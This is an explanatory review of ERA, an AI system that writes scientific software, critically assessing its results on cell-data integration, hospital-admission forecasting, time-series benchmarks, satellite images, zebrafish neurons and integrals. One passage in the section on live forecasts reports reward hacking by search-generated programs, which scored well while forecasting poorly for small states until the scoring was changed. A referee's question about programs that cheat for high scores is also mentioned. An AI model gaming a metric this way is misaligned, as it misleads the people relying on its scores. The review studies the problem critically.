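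The case for excluding scANVI is stronger, because it trains on the same cell-type labels that the metrics use to score its output. It ranks above ComBat on all six metrics for keeping cell types together. The team treated it as a control, so ERA's 40 successes are wins over methods that don't train on the labels.

The team also checked whether ERA had merely found better settings for existing methods. They tuned the published methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically. Experts chose the ranges to search, and Optuna ran five trials for each setting, so a method with six settings got 30 trials. ERA still did better overall than the tuned methods.

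That makes light tuning an unlikely explanation for the gains, though the comparison involved unequal effort because ERA tried 500 programs in each search. For the best program, the ablation is more convincing, since adding ComBat changes the method in a way that no setting of BBKNN would have.

### Objections to the benchmark

In the *Peer Review File*, the referee who called ERA's gains modest also questions the benchmark, because its cell-type labels came from clusters that other models had found and so provide no clear ground truth. A high ARI score shows that a method agrees with the earlier analysis. If that analysis split one cell type in two by mistake, a method that repeated the mistake would score higher than one that corrected it.

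The referee also argues that integration probably removes real biological differences when the batches are different patients. ERA's search data has this problem, because the team counted each donor as a batch. People differ in their genes, age and medical history, and the search rewarded programs for making cells from different donors look alike. The referee suggests a cleaner comparison, in which laboratories sequence the same sample side by side on different machines, so that any consistent difference would be technical.

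A further objection is that batch integration is a preprocessing step and doesn't itself produce biological insights. The referee suspects that the team chose it because a benchmark already existed. This matters less because later analyses of merged data depend on this step, so a better tool could improve many of them. Still, the study doesn't test whether ERA's programs lead biologists to better conclusions. Researchers could test this by merging batches that contain a known difference between patients and healthy people and checking whether that difference remains in the merged data.

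The referee concedes that the faults lie in the task and the benchmark, and that ERA did improve the metric as directed.

The authors came closest to replying when another referee asked about programs that earn high scores by cheating. They said that the test data was far larger than the search data and quite different from it. That is a good answer to the worry that ERA had overfitted to particular cells, but it doesn't address the labels, because the same kind of label guided the search and decided the final scores.

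*Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting*, by a bioinformatics developer, is more positive. The developer writes that the single-cell gains "appear real and meaningful" and that the best hybrids are fairly easy to understand, but warns that a lead on a benchmark doesn't always carry over to other datasets or applied work, and calls independent replication critical.

### The leaderboard since the experiment

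ERA's comparison uses the July 2025 leaderboard. A newer release of *Batch Integration*, by Mueller, Luecken and colleagues, lists 24 methods and 17 metrics, and none of the methods is labeled as ERA's. One new entry, Density-Adaptive BBSG, ranks first on both iLISI and PCR, so ERA's 40 methods may no longer beat every method listed.

The newer release also has only 1,862 of the 3,162 results it should contain. The share of missing results rose from 14% to 87% for UCE, and from under 10% to 86% for SCALEX, one of the nine methods that ERA tried to improve. If missing results still counted as 0, both methods would drop to near the bottom of the ranking, however good their remaining results were. Ranking ERA's programs against the current field would require running them on the new metrics and comparing methods only where both have results.

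## Forecasting hospital admissions

Unlike biologists merging gene data, who have no answer key, forecasters can check their predictions against actual results within weeks. The CDC uses this quick feedback in its *forecast hubs*, where research groups submit predictions of US hospital admissions every week in a standard format. It runs a hub for COVID-19, an older one for influenza called FluSight, and a new one for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious chest infections in babies and old people.

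A full entry to the COVID-19 hub covers 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. For each place and week, the group submits 23 *quantiles*, which are values that the true count has a stated probability of falling below. If the 5% quantile is 70, the group estimates a 5% chance of fewer than 70 admissions. Each full entry therefore contains 52 × 4 × 23 = 4,784 numbers.

The quantiles matter because nobody can forecast admissions precisely. On 2 December 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) put the likely national total for the week ending 19 December between 14,200 and 53,300. That range came from CDC's ensemble, which combined 53 forecasts from 43 groups.

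Ensembles are hard to beat because the errors of different models partly cancel, so a system that reliably did so would be a real advance. In the 2023–24 flu season, the ensemble did better than 27 of 28 models, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. A baseline that carries the latest count forward did better than nine of them. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, while the best type of individual model changed from season to season.

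### The Weighted Interval Score

The hubs grade forecasts with the Weighted Interval Score (WIS), which ERA tried to lower in this task. WIS treats the 23 quantiles as a median and 11 intervals, pairing the lowest quantile with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on.

Take an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the true count $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Its score is

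$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ y-u)$$

The first term penalizes wide intervals. The other two penalize a miss, and they do so more heavily for an interval that claimed to be nearly certain. The WIS is a weighted average over the median $m$ and all $K$ intervals:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

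For a small example, suppose a forecast has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 90 to 115 and a 90% interval from 70 to 150, and that hospitals then record 120 admissions. The median contributes half its error of 20, or 10. The 50% interval is 25 wide and misses by 5, so its score is 25 + 4 × 5 = 45, and its weight of 0.25 turns that into 11.25. The 90% interval contains the true count, so it costs only its width of 80 times 0.05, or 4. The sum is 25.25, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 10.1. The table compares this forecast with two more confident ones:

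| Forecast | 50% interval | 90% interval | WIS if 101 are admitted | WIS if 120 are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 90 to 115 | 70 to 150 | 4.3 | 10.1 |
| Narrow | 98 to 102 | 95 to 106 | 0.8 | 17.4 |
| Only the number 100 | 100 to 100 | 100 to 100 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Narrow intervals score well when they contain the actual value and badly when they miss it. For a forecast with no spread, the WIS is the size of the error, as in the mean absolute error from the first section.

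The score is measured in admissions, so large states dominate the average. A forecast that is 20% off raises the average about a hundred times as much in a state with 2,000 admissions as in one with 20. Forecasters often compare two models using the *relative WIS*, which is the first model's average score divided by the second's. A value below 1 means the first model did better.

### The retrospective COVID-19 study

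For *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, the team made retrospective forecasts for the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. They ran several new searches of 2,000 nodes each for every forecasting period. Programs could train on records going back to August 2020, and each search scored them on the six weeks just before the period. The team used the program with the best score to forecast the next two weeks, then moved the window forward and repeated the process.

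The result, called Google Retrospective, is therefore a series of programs rather than a single model. None of the searches was given a research idea. The programs averaged a WIS of 26 over the season, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble, and scored better than the ensemble in most states.

The moving window is a sensible design because every program had to forecast weeks that were not used to choose it. But ERA's programs had more complete data than the groups in the CDC hub, because the team used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the entire season. Hospitals report late and correct their figures. Suppose that by the deadline for a forecast, a state's hospitals have reported 60 admissions for the previous week, and that late reports eventually raise the total to 100. The hub groups had to work with the 60, and a group that extended the trend from that figure would forecast far too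 low, while ERA's programs could use the 100.

The team disclosed this in half a sentence of the paper's methods section, about "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". In the supplement, the team nevertheless attributes the improvement to better prediction and not to "statistical artifacts". When the preprint came out in September 2025, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* was more reserved about this result than about the gene data. Its author, a developer who had submitted forecasts to the COVID-19 hub during the pandemic, warned that models that look strong on past seasons often fail in real time, partly because hospitals fill in or correct figures later.

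### How much the revised data helped

Bracher and Funk (2026) measured the effect in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. Bracher is at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Funk at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and neither worked on ERA. Google's team gave them the forecasts on request, and they compared these with the ensemble's in 1,430 *state-weeks*, each of which is one place on one forecast date.

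In the nine state-weeks where the latest figure later changed by the most admissions, the average WIS was 88 for Google Retrospective and 189 for the ensemble. Those nine cases are fewer than 1% of the total but account for 20% of the difference between the two. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounts for 28% of the difference, and reporting is especially unreliable around the holidays.

Next they sorted all the state-weeks by how much the last available figure changed:

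| Change in the last figure | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS (Google Retrospective ÷ ensemble) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA's programs and the ensemble did equally well where the ensemble's members had essentially the same latest figure as ERA's programs. ERA's programs led by 31% where that figure was later revised by more than a quarter. Bracher and Funk conclude that the revisions explain virtually the entire gain.

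That claim is a little stronger than this table alone can support. ERA's programs still led by 8% where the last figure changed by only 1% to 5%, and by 7% across all groups except the most heavily revised. Sorting by the number of admissions supports the claim better. In the 61% of state-weeks where the last figure changed by 10 admissions or fewer, the lead was only 2%. Neither way of sorting accounts for changes to older figures. Rerunning the searches on the data as they stood each week would test the claim directly, and this is possible because old versions of the data are archived.

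Until someone does that, the result of 26 against 29 should not count as evidence that ERA beat the ensemble. Bracher and Funk still find it impressive that the programs matched the ensemble, and it is, because the programs used only admissions and populations data. But they may not match it in live use. A program trained only on corrected figures can't account for how unreliable the newest figure is, so its prediction intervals may be too narrow.

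The problem also affects two other results from the ERA paper. ERA's versions of existing COVID models beat six of the eight originals, but the originals had to forecast from unrevised data. The 14 methods that beat the ensemble in the team's separate three-week test had the same advantage. Comparisons between a hybrid and its parents don't have this problem, because all of those programs were ERA's and used the same records.

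### The three-week test

The final test of the hybrids and other methods built from research ideas used forecasts dated 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. Even with revised data, Google Retrospective did worse than the ensemble on these dates, with an average WIS of 14.39 against 12.85. The best hybrid scored 11.63, 9% better than the ensemble.

All three scores are far below the season's averages because few people were in hospital with COVID-19 by April. A gap of about one admission in the average WIS over three quiet weeks is weak evidence of how a model would do in a winter wave. The 11.63 is also the best of 50 test scores, so luck probably improved it somewhat. Luck can't explain all of it, since the same hybrid came second in the six validation weeks, but anyone choosing by validation scores alone would have chosen a different model.

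The team used the 1 May version of the data, but some of the weeks in this test ended after that date. The last week of the forecast dated 12 April ends on 3 May, and the last two weeks of the forecast dated 19 April end on 3 May and 10 May. The paper counts all 12 combinations of date and horizon, which makes 624 forecasts for the 52 places. Three of those combinations end after 1 May, so the true counts for 156 of the forecasts must come from a later release of the data. This is not a fault, because outcomes that hospitals had not yet reported on 1 May couldn't have influenced the programs. But the programs had the 1 May version of the data for the weeks just before each forecast, which the groups in the hub did not have.

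### What the winning hybrids combined

The best hybrid had two parents. One, from a group at Indiana University, uses a *renewal equation*, which derives new infections from recent ones:

$$I_t = R_t \sum_{s\ge 1} w_s\, I_{t-s}$$

Here $I_t$ is the number of new infections at time $t$, $w_s$ is the share of transmission that happens $s$ steps after a person is infected, and $R_t$ is the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each case infects. If $R_t$ stays at 1.2 and all transmission happens exactly one week after infection, 100 new infections lead to 120 the next week, then 144, then about 173. The model estimates $R_t$ from recent data.

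The other parent, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a seasonal model, which ignores the current wave and so predicts the same admissions in a bad year as in a mild one. A renewal equation with a fixed $R_t$ above 1 makes the opposite mistake, because it projects the current wave's growth forward without end. A mixture might therefore do better than either.

The most common parents of the successful hybrids are this seasonal model and the University of Massachusetts model that predicts each value from the previous six. The authors infer that the best forecasts start from historical averages and recent trends, then add more complicated methods. They also say that pairing the renewal equation with the six-value model bases a forecast on how disease spreads while letting it respond quickly to new data. With a seasonal base, they say, boosted decision trees can model mainly the short-term departures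 from it.

These explanations are plausible and would be familiar to forecasters, but they are based on which methods recur among the winners of a three-week test. In the gene study, the team removed ComBat from the best program and measured the effect. Testing the best COVID hybrid without its seasonal part, and then without its renewal part, would show whether it needs both.

### Live forecasts in the 2025–26 season

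Live forecasting avoids the problem of revised data because a group submits its forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Google began sending forecasts to FluSight when the season's challenge opened in November 2025, according to Google Research (2026). It joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs late that year. The flu forecasts covered every state at every horizon.

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, report the outcome. The system wrote a varied set of models for each disease, and the team combined them into ensembles. These consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles. Google's announcements put the ranks as follows:

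| Disease | Google's first forecasts | Standing in late April 2026 | Season average in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | November 2025 | At or near the top of the public leaderboard | Best of all groups |
| COVID-19 | Late 2025 | At or near the top of the public leaderboard | Best of all groups |
| RSV | Late 2025 | Strong in Google's internal analysis; no public leaderboard | Best of all groups |

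The last column comes from a chart by Dorfman and Brenner of each model's WIS relative to the CDC ensemble. In their text, they describe Google's results more cautiously, as "at or near the top" for all three viruses. They also refer to public CDC leaderboards for all three, although Google Research had written three weeks earlier that RSV had none. The RSV result is the hardest of the three for an outsider to check.

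Google's first place for flu is an unusual result. In 2023–24 only one model, from the University of Massachusetts, beat the CDC ensemble. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* also found that teams tend to become more accurate the more years they take part, and this was Google's first season. The ensemble is hard to beat because CDC builds it from all the submissions. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's flu ensemble among the contributors, so Google was partly competing against its own forecasts.

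### What changed between the two studies

For the retrospective study in the *Nature* paper, the team chose one program for each period. The system that did well in the live 2025–26 season was instead an ensemble, which protects against a run of poor forecasts like the one Google Retrospective had in April 2025. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), a page on which Carnegie Mellon's forecasting group compares flu models, also lists a second Google entry, FluBoostQR.

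Martinson and colleagues also describe two changes to how the search evaluates programs. One is to measure errors on a logarithmic scale, which they found prevents *reward hacking*, where a program earns a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. With ordinary errors, a program can score well while forecasting poorly for small states, because they hardly affect the average. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast that is 20% too high adds about the same error in Wyoming as in California.

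The other change is an automated judge that checks whether a program follows the scientific theory in its prompt. In the earlier study, people had to check this by reading the code. Automating the check would make it practical to test far more ideas, provided the judge is reliable.

The manuscript calls the system autonomous, which fairly describes how it writes and improves models. But people decided to switch from one program to an ensemble, chose the scoring scale and set up the judge. Google Research names five people who led the forecasting work. Neither of Google's announcements explains how much anyone reviewed or adjusted the forecasts from week to week. A health department with a smaller staff would need to know this before trying to do the same.

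### Who kept the score

One of those five people is Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, where Google's team ranked first. He was also a consultant on Google's project, is an author of the manuscript about the live forecasts, and commented on a draft of the ERA paper. Google Research disclosed the consultancy in the same sentence that cited his leaderboards.

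This is a conflict of interest, but there is little opportunity to report a false result. The hubs collect the forecasts before the outcomes are known and keep them, so anyone can recompute the scores. Delphi already scores both of Google's flu models alongside several dozen others. A leaderboard's owner still has some choice in how to rank the models, such as which weeks to average and which scale to use. Google Research's chart ranks forecasts by WIS on a logarithmic scale. A model that leads on that scale can fall behind on the ordinary one if it does badly in large states, so it would help to see both rankings.

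The best outside support comes from Bracher and Funk, who have no stake in ERA and had just criticized its earlier result. They call the real-time performance convincing and accept that Google's ensemble ranked first for all three diseases. They see no conflict with their own findings because the method had changed substantially and models' relative performance can vary widely between seasons.

That second reason also limits what we can conclude from the live result. The same team forecast all three diseases with the same system in the same winter, so they are not three independent tests. Google's COVID-19 and RSV entries also began partway through that winter. The CDC flu page for 2 December 2026 again lists Google's ensemble, so a second season of live scores is now under way.

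## Time series, satellite images, zebrafish neurons and hard integrals

Hospital admissions are one kind of *time series*, a quantity measured at regular intervals. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark from Salesforce, tests whether a forecasting method works on many kinds. It has 28 datasets from seven fields, with measurements ranging from one per second to one per year. Different frequencies and forecast lengths turn the 28 datasets into 97 tasks, which the ERA team also calls datasets.

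### How GIFT-Eval scores a forecast

The team used the benchmark's *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which compares a forecast's average miss with that of a very simple method. The simple method is the *seasonal naive forecast*, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as last Monday's sales for next Monday. For a series with $n$ past values, a season of $m$ steps and forecasts of the next $h$ values,

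$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

Suppose a bakery's daily sales have typically differed by 20 loaves from those on the same weekday a week before. A forecast that misses by 15 loaves on average has a MASE of 15/20, or 0.75. Because the units cancel, the benchmark can combine scores from series measured in different units, such as loaves and megawatts.

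The benchmark then divides each MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same test data. If the naive forecast scores 1.2, the bakery forecast gets 0.75/1.2, or about 0.63. The team averaged these ratios with a geometric mean, so halving the error on one dataset offsets doubling it on another. The seasonal naive forecast always gets 1, and lower scores are better.

### Ninety-two programs and one library

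*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes two approaches to GIFT-Eval. In the first, ERA ran a separate 300-node search for each of 92 datasets, and the programs could use standard machine-learning libraries. The winning programs mostly used boosted decision trees, combined several models or split a series into simpler parts. In the second approach, a single program had to forecast all 97 datasets using only basic arithmetic and table tools and a library of public holidays.

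| Method on the May 2025 leaderboard | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ERA, one program per dataset | Code from 92 searches | 0.671 |
| TTM-R2, fine-tuned | Foundation model with further training | 0.679 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | Foundation model | 0.680 |
| TabPFN-TS | Foundation model | 0.692 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | Foundation model | 0.725 |
| ERA, one library for all | Code from basic tools | 0.734 |
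| PatchTST | Ordinary neural network | 0.762 |
| Auto-ARIMA | Classical statistics | 0.964 |
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 1.000 |

The separate programs beat all 30 rivals, though they lead the best of them by only 1.2%. That lead is probably not just luck in the searches. The score on a single dataset usually varies by 5% between searches, but this score averages 92 searches, so it should vary by only about 0.5% if the searches vary independently.

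ERA's average score of 0.671 may understate its performance, because the team gave it the naive baseline's score on the five largest datasets, which needed too much computing. If that score was 1, ERA's average on the other 92 was about 0.66.

The result's weakness is that it compares different kinds of product. A foundation model has already learned from a large collection of series and can forecast a new one immediately, whereas ERA's first approach needs another 300 programs for every new dataset.

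The single library avoids this. It builds a forecast from parts, and each part models only what the earlier ones left unexplained. For a Saturday that is also a public holiday, the bakery's forecast might go like this:

1. Start from a base level, such as the median of recent days: 100 loaves.
2. Add the recent trend, which the library gradually flattens so that growth doesn't continue forever: +6.
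3. Add the usual difference for that day of the week: +20.
4. Add the typical effect of a holiday: −30.
5. Add part of the latest unexplained error, which fades for dates further ahead: +2.

The forecast is 98 loaves. The library has eight preset configurations that use different versions of these steps, and one is just a seasonal naive forecast. For each dataset, validation data determine which preset makes the final forecast.

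The library scored 0.734, behind four foundation models but ahead of all 12 rivals that were ordinary neural networks or statistical methods. That is impressive for code that a forecaster can follow step by step. Its main weakness is that it has never been tested on an unfamiliar dataset, because the search tried to lower the average error over the whole benchmark. One preset checks for holidays in the United States, Germany, China, Britain, Canada and Australia, and would need editing for a shop in Brazil.

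People also changed the library's instructions between searches. The final 0.734 is a test score, but the paper doesn't specify which data the earlier versions' scores came from. If those were test scores too, the team knew how the library did on the test data when it decided what to change.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

The abstract of the first manuscript of *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* claimed state-of-the-art software for time-series forecasting. In the peer review file, a referee called this claim false. The team had compared ERA with the leaderboard of 18 May 2025, and the referee listed strong methods that came later: TiRex, Toto, TimeCopilot and Chronos-2. TimeCopilot was especially relevant because it also uses an AI agent.

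The authors defended using the old snapshot by saying that the benchmark had changed. Its maintainers corrected the data and scoring on 24 July 2025, added a category for agents on 5 August, and on 25 August redefined "zero-shot" because many foundation models had trained on test data. The authors said they chose not to submit ERA's results to the live leaderboard, to avoid unsound comparisons.

These are good reasons to measure the search on a fixed snapshot, but they don't support a claim about the state of the art in a paper that came out a year later. Despite the changes, the team could have made a newer comparison by running its finished programs on the corrected data. This wouldn't have required a new search or a newer Gemini model, which might have memorized solutions.

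The referee also objected that the team had scored only single-number forecasts. Forecasters usually report the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) too, which grades a whole probability distribution, much as the Weighted Interval Score grades a set of quantiles. The team answered that ERA's programs for this task produce one number per date, so a CRPS would need either invalid assumptions about the distribution or a new search that takes a lot of computation. They added that ranking the leaderboard by CRPS or by MASE gives nearly the same order.

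The authors overstate this difficulty. A program can collect its own errors on past data and use their spread to put a range around each new forecast, on the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones. Several of ERA's COVID-19 programs did something similar. The near-identical rankings don't help ERA much either, because the ranked methods were built to give probabilities.

In the second round, the referee called the claim "highly problematic", and the authors replied that they had removed it from the abstract. They added that the separate programs "might still be SOTA" but gave no new scores. They also proposed describing the library as one of very few entries that were not foundation models, though their own table showed that 12 of the 30 rivals in May 2025 were not foundation models either. The published text doesn't include the proposed description.

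The leaderboard has changed a lot since May 2025, when Salesforce's Moirai models scored 0.785 or worse, behind both of ERA's solutions. In an undated announcement, Salesforce ranked the newer Moirai 2.0 first by MASE among models without leaked test data. On the leaderboard of 7 July 2026, a system from the company Racine.ai, described in *RacineCast-1*, ranked first both by MASE and by a score for quantile forecasts. It is a weighted average of four foundation models, all versions of Toto, TiRex and Chronos, which are three of the four families the referee had named. ERA has no entry on that leaderboard, and its scores on the old data can't be placed in the new ranking.

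### Labelling satellite images

The paper covers the last three problems in one paragraph and leaves the details to the supplement. A referee had found the later experiments in the first manuscript formulaic and less thorough. One of the three problems is *semantic segmentation*, which means labelling each pixel of an image as, for example, building, water or trees. Researchers use it to track changes in land use and to assess damage after disasters. It is difficult because buildings vary in size and shape, and the same place can look very different depending on the season and time of day.

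The Dense Labeling Remote Sensing Dataset (DLRSD) has 17 labels. The team used 80% of its images for training and the other 20%, or 420 images, for testing. The quality score is the *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each label, it divides the number of pixels that the program labels correctly by the number that have the label in the program's answer, in the true one, or in both:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{predicted} + \text{true} - \text{correct}}$$

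If an image has 100 pixels of water and a program marks 90 pixels as water, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/(90 + 100 − 80), or about 0.73. The mIoU averages the IoU over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Program | Year | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| ERA, SegFormer | 2025 | 0.82 |
| ERA, UNet++ | 2025 | 0.81 |
| ERA, U-Net | 2025 | 0.80 |
| RE-Net | 2021 | 0.762 |
| FURSformer | 2023 | 0.753 |
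| SCGLU-Net | 2024 | 0.666 |
| MA-UNet | 2022 | 0.619 |
| W13 Net | 2025 | 0.580 |

All three ERA programs build on existing neural networks. Two of them pair a standard segmentation network with an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All three label several flipped or rotated copies of each image, undo the flips and rotations in the results, and average them to reduce mistakes. The best program changed its training images in the simplest ways and used the fewest copies. ERA's contribution, as on the gene data, was to find a good combination of known parts.

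The supplement to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* does not make clear whether the 420 test images also guided the search. The team writes that it validated performance on those images "for each experiment" and mentions no separate validation set. Read literally, this means the search kept the programs that scored best on the test images, which would bias the final scores upward.

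Two things suggest that the search did not use the test images. The authors say in general terms that they kept test scores away from the search, as noted in the first section. Also, the best U-Net program scored 0.815 in its search tree but only 0.80 in the final table. We would expect a small drop like this if the search had used other images, though randomness in retraining the network could also cause it.

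Even on the worse reading, bias probably doesn't explain the whole lead. The U-Net search reached 0.769 at rewrite 77, passing RE-Net's 0.762, and 0.793 at rewrite 102. So ERA overtook the best published score before it had tried enough programs for luck to help much. The slow climb from 0.80 at rewrite 173 to 0.815 almost 600 rewrites later is more doubtful, because by then the search was choosing among hundreds of programs with nearly equal scores.

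Another problem with the comparison to published methods is that the scores come from separate papers, and the supplement doesn't establish that those papers used the same training and test images. The best published score in the table is also the oldest, and the newest is the worst, so the methods were probably not all designed to maximize this score. W13 Net, for example, is a lightweight network, and its designers may have accepted a lower score to keep it small. Retraining RE-Net on the team's own split would be a much better test.

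### Predicting the neurons of a zebrafish

The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench) uses a recording of nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. For two hours, researchers showed the animal different visual scenes while a microscope recorded the light from fluorescent molecules in its neurons. The data contain the activity of 71,721 neurons at 7,879 time points, about 0.9 seconds apart. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann, the benchmark's first author, is also an author of the ERA paper, so the team knew the data well.

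A program sees four time steps of neural activity, covering less than four seconds, and has to predict the next 32, which cover about 29 seconds. The quality score is the mean absolute error over these predictions. Most earlier methods worked on the list of neurons. The best earlier method was a network that worked on the three-dimensional video of the brain, which preserves each neuron's position but takes far more computing.

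ERA's program works on the list. It uses how each neuron's activity has just changed, and learns one set of numbers that describes each neuron and another that summarizes the state of the whole brain. A neural network combines these to predict all 32 moments at once. The summary lets every prediction draw on the other neurons, which was hard with earlier methods.

This program beat every earlier method, including the video network, except when predicting one step ahead. The scoring helps explain the exception. If all 32 steps count equally, the first contributes only about 3% of the average, so improving it would barely change the score. The team then ran a second search that scored only one-step predictions. The resulting program lets the model vary the weight it gives each neuron when summarizing the brain's activity, and it outperformed the other methods at predicting one step ahead.

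No single ERA program was best at every distance, so anyone who wanted the best forecasts throughout would have to run both. Training both still takes far less computing than training the video network, as the earlier section on running costs showed.

The main weakness is still that the work relies on a single fish. The programs learn a description of each of its neurons, and those descriptions wouldn't carry over to another animal because the neurons don't match one to one. The published comparison also covers only forecasts made from a short stretch of past activity. The supplement implies that the video network's advantage was smaller when methods were given more past activity, so with a longer stretch, simpler rivals might do better and ERA's programs might gain less.

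A good forecast doesn't explain how the brain works, so the team asked ERA to use Jaxley, a library for simulating neurons. The best program models each neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how electric currents through a cell's membrane make it fire. It then uses a neural network to correct the results based on patterns across the whole brain, rather than simulating the connections between neurons. The program did about as well as the earlier methods that work on lists of neurons, but it didn't beat the video network. Its correction step has no direct biological meaning. In a later study of a simulated zebrafish, ERA also relied on statistical shortcuts until it received the wiring diagram.

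### Integrals that defeat the standard routine

An integral measures the area under a curve, and scientists often have to compute one numerically because no formula is available. Python programmers commonly use `quad()`, a function built on the 1980s package QUADPACK. The function evaluates the curve at selected points, then estimates the area and the error in that estimate. Curves that oscillate forever are difficult for `quad()` because it handles an infinite range by squeezing it into a finite one, which crowds infinitely many waves together at one end.

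The team took integrals with known answers from a standard reference work, used Gemini to convert them to code, filled in random values for the parameters and checked the results by hand. It kept only the cases where the actual error in the answer from `quad()` was larger than the function's error estimate, and where that estimate was no more than 2% of the answer. These failures are dangerous because the small error estimate makes a wrong answer look reliable. This left 38 oscillating integrals, which the team split at random into 19 for the search and 19 for the final test.

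For a program's result $r$ and the true answer $a$, the score is

$$-\log\left(1 + \left|\frac{r-a}{a}\right|\right)$$

An exact answer scores 0. The logarithm keeps one wildly wrong answer from dominating the search. The first program to receive a score got −27.8 on the search integrals, and the best of about 1,000 got −0.85.

The winning program cuts the infinite range into pieces, integrates each piece with `quad()` and adds the results. For an oscillating curve, the pieces can alternate between positive and negative, so the running total swings above and below the answer. The program then applies *Euler's transformation*, which repeatedly averages neighbouring totals so that the swings cancel.

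A simple example is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\sin x}{x}\,dx = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.5708$$

The curve crosses zero at every multiple of $\pi$. Cutting it there gives pieces with areas of 1.8519, −0.4338, 0.2566, −0.1826 and 0.1418. The table shows the running totals and their averages. Each average is the mean of the number to its left and the number directly above that one.

| Pieces | Running total | Averaged once | Twice | Three times | Four times |
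|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8519 | | | | |
| 2 | 1.4182 | 1.6350 | | | |
| 3 | 1.6748 | 1.5465 | 1.5908 | | |
| 4 | 1.4922 | 1.5835 | 1.5650 | 1.5779 | |
| 5 | 1.6340 | 1.5631 | 1.5733 | 1.5691 | 1.5735 |

After five pieces, the plain total is still 4% too high, but the last average is within 0.2% of the answer. Reaching that accuracy by addition alone would take almost 120 pieces. ERA's program can also make later pieces longer to cover the far end of the range more quickly.

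Before reaching this method, the search raised the score at rewrite 161 by using a tangent function to map the infinite range to a finite one, much as `quad()` does. By rewrite 411, it had removed such transformations and relied on Euler's method instead.

On 17 of the 19 test integrals, the program came within 3% of the right answer. The standard function, `quad()`, failed on all 19, but the team had chosen them for that reason. The result shows that ERA can repair a known kind of failure, but not how often the new program would beat `quad()` on the integrals that scientists ordinarily meet. An error of 3% is also large for numerical integration, where users often expect many correct digits.

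The test integrals are fairly similar to the ones that guided the search. One formula, $(\cos a - \cos(anx))\sin(mx)/x$, appears in both sets, and several others differ only slightly. Two of the test integrals, including the integral of $x\cos(ax^2)\cos(2bx)$, don't converge in the ordinary sense. Their waves get narrower but also taller, so the running total never settles. The reference work gives the value that the total swings around, and Euler's averaging is well suited to finding it. It is harsh to count it as a failure when `quad()` doesn't find that value.

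The method is old, and the team acknowledges in the supplement that standard techniques exist for such problems. QUADPACK's QAWF routine handles curves that are a function multiplied by a single sine or cosine wave. Like ERA's program, it integrates piece by piece and speeds up the convergence of the sum. ERA's program is more general because the user doesn't have to identify the wave, but the team compared it only with `quad()`, not with these specialized methods.

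The team suggests that the program could replace `quad()` in everyday use. It always tries `quad()` first and switches to Euler's method only if `quad()` crashes, returns no valid number or reports a large error. This seems to conflict with how the team chose its cases, since `quad()` had reported an error of at most 2% on all of them. The program probably calls `quad()` with different settings or treats much smaller errors as large. Either way, it would still return a wrong answer whenever `quad()` is wrong and reports a tiny error. The team published no test on integrals that `quad()` already gets right, so the claim that the program is just as accurate on those is based on how the code works.

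## Scientific problems that need a score of their own

Five of ERA's six benchmark tasks require predictions. In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 1 argues that success on such tasks demonstrates good engineering, not scientific discovery. In the referee's view, solving a scientific problem means reasoning about theory, mechanisms or mathematical frameworks, which people can do with little data and no predictive model. For example, a program can forecast hospital admissions accurately without including anything about why people fall ill.

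The authors agreed that the benchmarks mostly tested prediction. They explained in February 2026 that they had chosen tasks that let them compare ERA directly with people, and that they had since used it on other kinds of problem. ERA derived formulas for the gravitational waves from cosmic strings in one project and worked out how a simulated neural circuit operates in another. They said the system had now "empirically proven it can achieve" genuine discovery.

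They also mentioned a third project, on how air traffic changes the amount of sunlight the Earth reflects, and said ERA had solved this long-open problem extremely quickly. Google's announcements of its ERA projects in April and May 2026 don't include it. A score for this problem would be hard to design because nobody can measure the same sky both with and without aircraft.

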